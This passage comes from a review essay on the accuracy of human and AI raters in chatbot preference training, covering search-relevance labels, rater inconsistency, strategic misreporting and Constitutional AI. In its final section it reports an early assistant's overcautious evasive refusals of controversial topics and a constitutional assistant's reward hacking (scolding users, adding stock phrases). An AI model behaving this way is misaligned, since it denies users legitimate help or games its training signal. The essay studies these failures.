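Thomas and colleagues do not report how accurate the typical crowd workers were. If the percentages are ratios, the workers' accuracy was at most 78%, because a 28% improvement on anything higher would exceed 100%. In that case, the workers got at least a fifth of the pairs wrong, and training removed much of that error.

GPT-4's lead over the employees is less certain. Microsoft chose the prompt because it matched searchers' labels well, and the table summarizes the company's experience without margins of error. A second experiment, on public data, shows how much the choice of prompt matters. In the TREC-Robust collection, trained assessors made up search topics and then graded documents for them, so the person who knew what the topic meant also supplied the label. Thomas and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with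 the assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Across 32 versions of the prompt, GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Forty-two paraphrases of the best version scored from 0.50 to 0.72. When other researchers had people regrade documents from the same collection, crowd workers scored between 0.24 and 0.52, and workers in a supervised laboratory scored 0.58.

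So GPT-4 could be worse than a crowd worker or better than a supervised one, depending on the wording of its prompt, and nobody could predict the effect of that wording by reading it. Microsoft used labels from the searchers themselves to tell good prompts from bad ones. A chatbot developer could quite easily do something similar by collecting a modest number of careful judgements from users and using them to choose and train its raters. The accuracy figures apply less well to chatbots, because a search result may simply be about the wrong thing, whereas two chatbot answers are often both on topic and differ in length, tone or emphasis.

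### Guessing someone else's taste in films

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Standing in Your Shoes*, tested how well outsiders could judge another person's taste in films, and gave them far more information than a chatbot rater normally gets. Sixteen users each chose 15 films they had seen, rated them out of five and wrote a sentence explaining each rating. Six recommendation algorithms proposed more films, which the users also rated. For each user, three of 19 other people read the 15 ratings and explanations, wrote down their impression of the user's taste, and estimated how the user would rate the new films. The final data covered 284 user-film pairs.

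An assessor gave exactly the user's rating 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time, which Lu and colleagues describe in their abstract as high accuracy. But the distribution of the users' ratings made them easy to guess. Always answering "four" would have been exactly right 31.4% of the time, and always answering "three" would have come within one point 76.2% of the time.

The assessors correctly judged whether a user liked a film (a rating of four or five) 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for answering "liked it" every time. Averaging three assessors' estimates slightly raised the share of exact matches, to about 36%. The assessors had most trouble with films the user disliked, and tended to guess too high.

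Preference training uses choices between two items, so the most relevant result is how often assessors put two films in the same order as the user did. They did so for 51% of pairs, or 54% with ties left out. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they counted pairs that only one side had tied, so it is hard to say how far above guessing this is. By the same measure, two assessors working on the same user agreed with each other 70% of the time. They seem to have formed similar but inaccurate pictures of the user. A developer who checked only whether raters agreed with one another would not have seen that they agreed with the user much less often.

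The assessors did much better at ranking the algorithms. Lu and colleagues ranked all six using the assessors' estimates and again using the users' own ratings, then compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.77 in the main test, compared with 0.28 for the usual method, which tests algorithms on films that users have already rated. An algorithm's score averages over many films, so errors about single films partly cancel.

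The same thing can happen with chatbots. Contractors could be right that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 overall, yet often disagree with the customer about individual prompts. Their judgments would be good enough for deciding which of two models to release, but wouldn't help a user whose taste is unlike the average. The film study is small, and most of its users were keen on films, so they may have had more definite tastes than most people and explained them better.

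### Reading emotions in other people's posts

Outsiders can also misread how someone feels. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year. They marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it "neutral". Six paid annotators then did the same from a screenshot of the post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post.

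Precision is the share of an outsider's choices that the author also made, and recall is the share of the author's choices that the outsider also made. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect match. Li and colleagues calculated each figure for every emotion and averaged it across emotions (the "macro" average), so grief counts as much as joy even if few posts express it.

| Outsiders | Precision | Recall | F1 |
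|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three scores are low. The language models scored higher than annotators who resembled the author, but only because the models found more of the emotions that authors had marked (higher recall). The emotions the models chose were no more likely to be right. On grief, sadness and curiosity, the similar annotators did about as well as the models or better.

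Annotators who shared the author's background did slightly better. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, similar ones averaged an F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar ones 0.28. When they took the majority vote of the three dissimilar annotators, the median post had an F1 of zero, so for at least half of the posts the vote included none of the author's emotions. This is partly because two of the three annotators had to pick the same emotion from a long list. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made a statistically detectable difference that was too small to matter in practice.

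The authors' labels were not perfect either. Some authors marked plainly emotional posts "neutral", and the researchers suspected that some labels were careless. They kept these labels because nobody else can check what a person felt. The authors were also labeling posts up to a year old, whereas Bing's searchers judged results while they still needed the information. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue for asking people as they write. For a commercial chatbot with more than 20,000 users, they built a system that picks out relevant messages, generates a question about each and immediately asks the writer. Some of the researchers list a company, Echo Group, as their affiliation and may have a commercial interest in the method.

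Most chatbot prompts ask for something, so a rater rarely has to infer the user's mood without other clues. The emotion results matter more when the right answer depends on the user's state of mind, as with the panicking speaker in Lambert's example.

### What the outsider can see

These three comparisons differ in how much of the information the outsider needed was written down. People type a query to tell a machine what they want, and the query is usually enough. When Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4 the assessor's one-line description of the topic, average kappa rose by only 0.01. A longer account of which documents should count as relevant added 0.06.

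Outsiders judging the emotions in social media posts did well when the author had written "happy" or "thank you", but badly on a post with a smiley face that introduced a pet dove called Toki, which the author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Many of their other failures were on comments from Reddit discussions that they could not see. In the film study, the assessors had 15 ratings to read, but a person can love one thriller and hate the next for reasons that those ratings did not show.

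Chatbot prompts vary in how much the best answer depends on who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (the categories overlap). The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person has high blood pressure.

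If missing information causes the gap, supplying it should help. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested this by asking crowdworkers to rate 100 replies from conversations about film recommendations, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the user's request and the reply. Others also saw the user's actual next message, which might reveal that the user had already watched the film or had wanted a different director.

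The median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56 when workers could see that message. Without it, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, treating a film of the right kind as a useful suggestion. Seeing the message also raised the correlation between their usefulness scores and two experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction from 0.55 to 0.66. The correlation for relevance fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.51, which makes sense because the original request is enough to tell whether a film is on topic.

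The study shows that the next message changed workers' judgments, but only suggests that it improved them, because the experts were outsiders too. Workers did not agree more overall when they saw the message. Kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance and barely changed for usefulness. Siro and colleagues point to 22 replies whose usefulness workers disagreed about more than the median without the message and less than the median with it. But about 50 replies started above the median, and chance alone could have moved half of them below it.

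Seeing the user's next message did not help ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as it had helped the workers, and its usefulness ratings correlated slightly less well with the experts'. That model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A more serious limitation is that the next message exists only after the user has read an answer. A developer with stored conversations could show these messages to raters or train on them directly, but a contractor comparing two newly written answers has no next message to see.

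Malaviya and colleagues instead used language models to make up the missing context. The models wrote questions that a helpful assistant might have asked, such as what the budget was for a holiday in Switzerland, along with possible answers. Three human evaluators then compared each pair of chatbot answers, with or without this context. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of evaluators who sided with the majority, so the score would be 67% if every pair split two to one.

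Without context, human agreement was 66% to 71%, depending on which models wrote the answers. Showing evaluators context raised it by about 3 to 5 points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. AI judges' agreement rose more, by about 8 to 11 points, possibly because they check each stated requirement more mechanically. Evaluators with context also cited style, tone or length less often when explaining their choices.

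The paper's most striking finding is that context can reverse which model wins, but human evaluators changed their preference only when the models also received the context and wrote new answers. The evaluators preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, and by 51% to 41% when only they had it. When the models had it too, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. AI judges given context switched to GPT-4o even on the original answers. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, context mainly made people less decided, raising ties from 4% to 18%.

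Outside judges can agree almost completely when somebody writes down exactly what a user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human annotators and an AI judge scored 2,830 pairs of answers against criteria written for a particular user, and favoured the same answer in 97.5% of them. Outsiders can evidently apply such criteria, but their agreement does not show that the criteria are right. If the invented context says that a coffee drinker has high blood pressure but the real user does not, every rater may agree on an answer that is wrong for that user.

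A general description of the user is easier to obtain, but it may not contain the useful facts. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 the profiles of participants in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 predicted which of two answers the participant had preferred and was right 72.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

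GPT-4 did equally well on the test when it saw only the least informative item from the profile. Adding up the counts that Dong and colleagues report gives about 72.7% correct in both versions. On this evidence, GPT-4 was picking the answer that most people would prefer and gained nothing from knowing who the person was. The profile did help with opinion survey questions, where accuracy was about 63% with the full profile and 59% with the least informative item. Human outsiders who read profiles did about as well as GPT-4 on those questions. The majority vote of three people matched the respondent's answer on 190 of 300 questions, and GPT-4 matched it on 187.

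GPT-4's ratings of its own certainty sometimes indicated when it had enough information to judge correctly. On PRISM, it was right about 90% of the time when its rating was above a set threshold, but this was the case for only 120 of 991 choices.

### Users' own prompts

The closest tests of the question that InstructGPT left open come from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. The votes are first-party labels because each voter wrote the prompt being answered.

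*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked its votes on a sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and either of two weaker models. Two experts read the same prompts and answers without seeing the vote, and fact-checked the answers with tools such as search engines. *VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check on a related site for conversations about images, with doctoral students as the experts. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports one on a related site for programming, where two experts with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 sessions before choosing.

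| Test | Experts' agreement with the user | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, ties left out | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

These outside experts did far better than the film assessors, though they had only the conversation to go on. In programming, they agreed with the user about as well as with each other, so being the person who asked made no measurable difference. That fits the pattern in the other fields, because anyone who runs a program can see much of what the user wanted from it. The gap is clearest in the contests with Llama-2-13B, where the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than with the user.

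*Chatbot Arena* attributes the gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is plausible, since only the experts were told to check the facts. But Thomas and colleagues do the opposite, counting any disagreement with the user as the outside judge's error. An expert with a search engine can better judge whether an answer is true, while the user can better judge whether it was the answer they needed. A vote doesn't record which of these decided it, so the percentages can't show how much of the gap comes from users missing factual errors and how much from experts not knowing what users needed.

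Arena's visitors are also imperfect examples of users. People go there to compare models, so some of their prompts are presumably tests rather than real requests. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that some visitors may vote carelessly because nothing rewards care, that others may vote to promote a particular model, and that many choices between similar answers may be arbitrary. The paper simulates how such votes affect the rankings but does not measure how common they are. Careless votes would lower the experts' agreement with users and make outside judges look worse than they are.

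Even careful users do not always choose the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

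This inconsistency limits how well any outsider could do. By the same arithmetic as for InstructGPT's contractors, an outsider who knew all of these ten people's favourites would still match only 68% to 80% of their votes, depending on whether the ten wavered on a few pairs or a little on all of them. Chatbot Arena's experts, at 73% to 83%, are already in or above that range. But their task was probably easier, because one of the two models was much stronger in every contest. The voters may therefore have been more consistent than these ten people, and the experts may have had more room to improve.

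## Raters without a settled opinion or with a stake in the result

Comparing a rater's choice with the user's assumes that both have a preference for the label to record. Raters with no opinion sometimes pick an answer anyway because the task requires one. Others have a clear opinion but sometimes report a different one to push the model further in the direction they want. In both cases, the training data looks the same as data from honest, considered choices.

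### Opinions made up on the spot

In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many labels do not reflect a genuine preference, especially on questions of value. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question asked months apart were barely related. Later experiments showed that wording also affects people's choices. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

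Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in preference data by searching PRISM for cases where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and sorted them into four kinds.

| What the label reflects | Example | One person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
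| No opinion | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| A fault in the measurement | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| A real but unsettled opinion | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

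The sorting depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the answer. They put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other routine exchanges under "no opinion", partly because of how they defined the category. They matched the prompt, the answer and the model but not the rest of the conversation, and a "you're welcome" might deserve a lower score after a conversation that went badly. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the table does not show how common each kind is among all labels.

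PRISM's participants scored answers in their own conversations, so the person who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100 was the user. The other dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to ordinary third-party rating. Its 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

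The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in software and 24% for the reactor pair. Some raters may not have understood the technical language. If so, they lacked knowledge rather than values, and a developer could fix that by hiring engineers. A single researcher also decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four ways to check whether a preference is genuine: repeat the question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, and compare a rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. None of these would reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting", because each rater is consistent.

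### Noise or unusual views

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half.

This would be a serious problem for developers if the inconsistent raters had answered at random, but the researchers did not identify them by retesting. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same size from that rater's scores. A ratio near 0 means that the rater scores everything in a theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means that the scores vary as much within a theme as in a random group.

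Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe requests. One rater gives 10 to each mild request and 90 to each severe one. Her scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is about 1 and she counts as inconsistent. Another rater gives 90 to everything about child safety and 10 to everything about privacy, regardless of severity. His scores don't vary within a theme, so his ratio is 0, the best possible, even though he may have considered only the topic of each request.

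The filter therefore can't separate careless raters from careful ones who judge each request on its details. Either group could explain why the raters with high ratios were more lenient. Random clicks on a 0–100 scale average 50, which is lenient if attentive raters average higher, and raters who read for detail may find more of the requests harmless.

The filter also removed half of the raters, since it kept only those below the median ratio. In simulations with five raters per prompt, keeping the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The researchers do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% or report what happens after removing a random half of the raters, which would presumably change some close verdicts too. They also leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

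Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filtering more directly in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. These were 19 of the 123 people who had rated chatbot conversations for safety and 40 of the 207 who had answered a survey about crowdwork. They tried three common methods of finding spammers from their labels alone. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two of the three helped, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because beyond that the average labels move away from those of the honest raters.

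The methods for detecting spammers work poorly because they assume that spammers answer randomly. Most of the real spammers gave labels much like anyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A person who always clicks the most common answer will agree with the other raters more often than an honest dissenter will. The evidence is limited to two datasets, because the spammers' responses had been lost or never published for almost all of the 22 that the researchers considered.

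This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' idea of comparing raters with themselves, as long as the comparison is a real retest. A person with unusual but steady views would pass a retest despite disagreeing with other raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how projects label data, argues that standard agreement scores reward projects for removing people who disagree with the others. Many of those people have good reasons for disagreeing. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined disagreements about whether online posts were sexist and classed 76% of them as valid differences of opinion, mostly because more than one label fitted the post.

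Keeping dissenters in the pool does not help much if only a few people rate each item. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool and three randomly chosen people judge each item, 73% of items will have no rater from that minority. With fifteen people per item, the figure falls to 21%. *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a method for separating spam from disagreement between groups, found in simulations that the method needs more labels per item to estimate smaller groups' views accurately.

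Some new training methods still treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable raters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method estimates this preference together with each rater's accuracy, and gives contested comparisons less weight during DPO. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the comparison can count for little more than half as much as a unanimous one, depending on a setting. This is a reasonable alternative to training with equal confidence on both. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. But the method infers accuracy from patterns of agreement among raters, so a rater with consistent minority tastes is likely to look unreliable.

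### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreement in two datasets that had kept each rater's individual judgement, MultiPref, with four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

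The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the apparent causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
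| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In a typical dispute about length, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. In an example of an unclear task, the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", PostgreSQL being a database program. One model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Only the person who wrote the prompt would know which response they meant. The researchers used their own judgement to assign causes to the disagreements, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

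A standard reward model largely fails to distinguish these disputes from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the difference was 1.34, much closer to agreement than to a tie. A language model trained on those scores gets nearly as much reward for giving an answer that only one side prefers as for giving one that everyone prefers.

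Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every vote, instead of the majority's choice, still did not clearly separate contested pairs of answers from agreed ones. In principle, this training should help, because an even split implies no difference in reward. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, improving by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find where people disagree, but would still have to decide what the chatbot should do there.

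### Asking the same person twice

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. Their examples show why a sensible person might prefer either answer, but not whether the same rater would make the same choice again. If raters often change their minds, some of their disagreement may not come from differences in taste.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how large this effect could be: participants' two judgments agreed in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were judging answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so inconsistency is not limited to third parties. The margin of error is at least 10 percentage points either way, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

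If everyone had identical tastes and picked the better answer 80% of the time, one person asked twice about the same pair would choose the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two different people would agree equally often. Four raters would be unanimous on only 41% of pairs, so a dataset like MultiPref could show some disagreement on 59% of pairs without any difference in taste. The real share due to wavering is probably lower, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs with only slight preferences, on which people waver most. Measuring that share would require asking MultiPref's raters about the same pairs again.

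Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) came close to such a test in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early dataset in two ways, at different times. In one task, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose one or neither. Students' scores implied the same verdict as their own direct choices 60% of the time. Two different students making direct choices agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered verdicts about as much as changing the person did. But when "no preference" counted as compatible with either answer, agreement was 88% for the same student across formats and 81% for different students.

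The format also affected which items caused strong disagreement. Only about a quarter of the most contested items in one task were among the most contested in the other. A developer who discards "ambiguous" items may therefore be discarding items that were poorly suited to one format. The students' instructions to judge "quality" were deliberately vague, which probably made their judgements less stable than detailed guidelines would have.

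Inconsistent labels can still be useful. The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for inconsistent choices, and treats a person who picks an answer 80% of the time as preferring it by 1.39 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences is defensible. They object when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first or how someone worded the request.

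*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with wavering by training and testing only on choices that people had called "much better", which left 291 pairs from 821 usable judgements. This gives a cleaner signal but discards slight preferences, even though preference training is now used largely for subtle matters of style. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items instead, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that only catches extreme cases. With 20 repeats, the standard error on a rater's consistency is about 10 percentage points, so someone who is 60% consistent can easily look as reliable as someone who is 80% consistent.

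### Raters who gain by exaggerating

A rater who cares how the finished model behaves may do better by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, which can be illustrated with one rater who cares only about detail and another who cares only about clarity. Answer A has half a point of each, while answer B has three-quarters of a point of detail and no clarity. If both raters report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and the first rater gets half a point. If she pretends to dislike clarity as much as the other rater likes it, clarity cancels out of the total and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains a quarter of a point, and the other rater loses half a point.

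Raters comparing answers can exaggerate a preference by picking the same answer more consistently than they honestly would. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who prefers an answer by 0.85 points would honestly pick it 70% of the time. If they pick it 99% of the time instead, the formula gives it a lead of 4.6 points. A retest would make this rater look more reliable than one who answers honestly, because their choices would rarely change.

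Exaggeration has the most effect when a developer estimates a separate reward for each rater and then combines them. If a single reward model pools everyone's comparisons, each rater's influence is limited by their share of the labels, though that share can be large, since about 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early data. Pooling still leaves raters an incentive to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work showing that, when raters' differences are hidden from the reward model, ordinary reward learning behaves like a Borda count, a voting system in which each option gets a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they quite like the rival.

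A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the highest possible average reward. That is half with two raters and one fortieth with 40, about the size of InstructGPT's team.

The proof treats preference training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. As the paper describes it, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. Following one rater works badly when all the others want the opposite, as does choosing between two fixed answers when both are useless to everyone. These are worst cases, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less. More data does not remove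 the limit, which comes from the raters' incentives and not from errors in estimating their preferences.

A lottery is another way to remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies "random dictatorships", which pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a lie changes the outcome only if the rater who lied is picked, and then it makes the outcome worse for them. The other raters' preferences have no effect, however strong they are.

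The limit is also less strict when the options lie along a single scale. Suppose three raters are choosing how strongly a medical chatbot should urge people to see a doctor, from 0 to 10. They prefer 2, 3 and 7, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7 (all honest) | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 10 (third rater exaggerates) | 5 | 3 |

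If three raters want scores of 2, 3 and 7, the third can move the mean from 4 to 5, closer to what they want, by reporting 10 instead of 7. The median stays at 3. The third rater could change it only by reporting a number below 3, which would move it further from 7. Likewise, the rater who wants 2 could only raise it, and the rater who wants 3 already has that result. But the median also ignores differences in strength, so it would still be 3 if the third rater truly wanted 10.

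Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible average reward.

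This guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Real answers often break the second assumption, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work with human raters.

It is also unclear how often raters misreport for this reason. A contractor may not care how the finished model handles a political question, but has good reason to guess what the company wants if it gives work to raters who agree with its researchers. Some people may join a rating project only to damage the model. Defences against such poisoning usually assume that a certain fraction of the data is hostile and try to limit its effect. People probably have a stronger incentive to exaggerate when the model's behaviour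 will affect them, particularly if the developer has promised to follow their decision. Developers could also pay raters in a way that makes honest answers serve their interests best, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

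## AI models as raters: Constitutional AI and its successors

Developers can avoid the incentives of paid raters by having a language model make the comparisons, a method called AI feedback. Anthropic tried this for a more practical reason. Its early assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. It had learned this from crowdworkers, who rewarded evasion when they judged harmlessness. The usual fix would have required new instructions and tens of thousands of new labels.

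In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them. They call the list a constitution, partly to point out that every developer trains a model on some principles, even if nobody has written them down.

### Critique and revision

The process starts with an assistant trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, which will help with almost anything. The researchers give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then ask it to identify ways in which this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy. Next they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the plan. The original prompt and the rewritten reply become an example for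 supervised fine-tuning, used in the same way as a reply written by a contractor.

The researchers wrote 16 principles, each with a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. They ran four rounds per prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. Of the 182,831 prompts, people wrote 42,496 and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, along with ordinary answers from the helpful assistant to keep the new model useful.

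The critiques were often wrong. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the model's fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the prompt had not mentioned children. The revisions still tended to be less harmful than the original answers, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. In large models, rewriting without a critique worked nearly as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably explain why the revision improved.

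### From principles to a reward model

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a base model, reads the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probability that the feedback model gives to each letter and scale the two so that they sum to one. If q is the probability of A, training the reward model lowers

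−q · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When q is 1, this is the ordinary loss for a person's choice of A. When q is 0.7, the loss is lowest if A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. A single AI label can therefore record a mild preference, while human raters would have to make many separate choices to show one. Reward models trained on these graded labels led to much better results than those trained on labels rounded to 0 or 1.

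The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made large models more accurate, but the written reasoning usually committed the model to one answer, so q was close to 0 or 1. Training on such confident labels made the assistants' responses more extreme. The researchers therefore kept q between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the difference in reward implied by any one label to 0.41 points. They chose this range because it worked better than a looser one, so the strength of these preferences came from the developers rather than the AI rater.

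The 182,831 AI comparisons covered only harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Although Constitutional AI used no human labels for harmlessness, people supplied more than two-fifths of the comparisons.

### The first comparison with human feedback

Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were almost never evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request.

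This was not a clean test of AI raters against human ones, because they had followed different instructions. The human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, in which researchers had not told workers to avoid rewarding evasion. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably lowered the score of the model trained on human labels. In a fairer test, human raters would have produced new labels using the new principles.

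The result is good evidence that a developer who finds a fault in its instructions can rewrite them and relabel everything with a model. The researchers did this again when too much training made the constitutional assistant scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. Training the reward model on AI labels did not prevent this reward hacking. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples.

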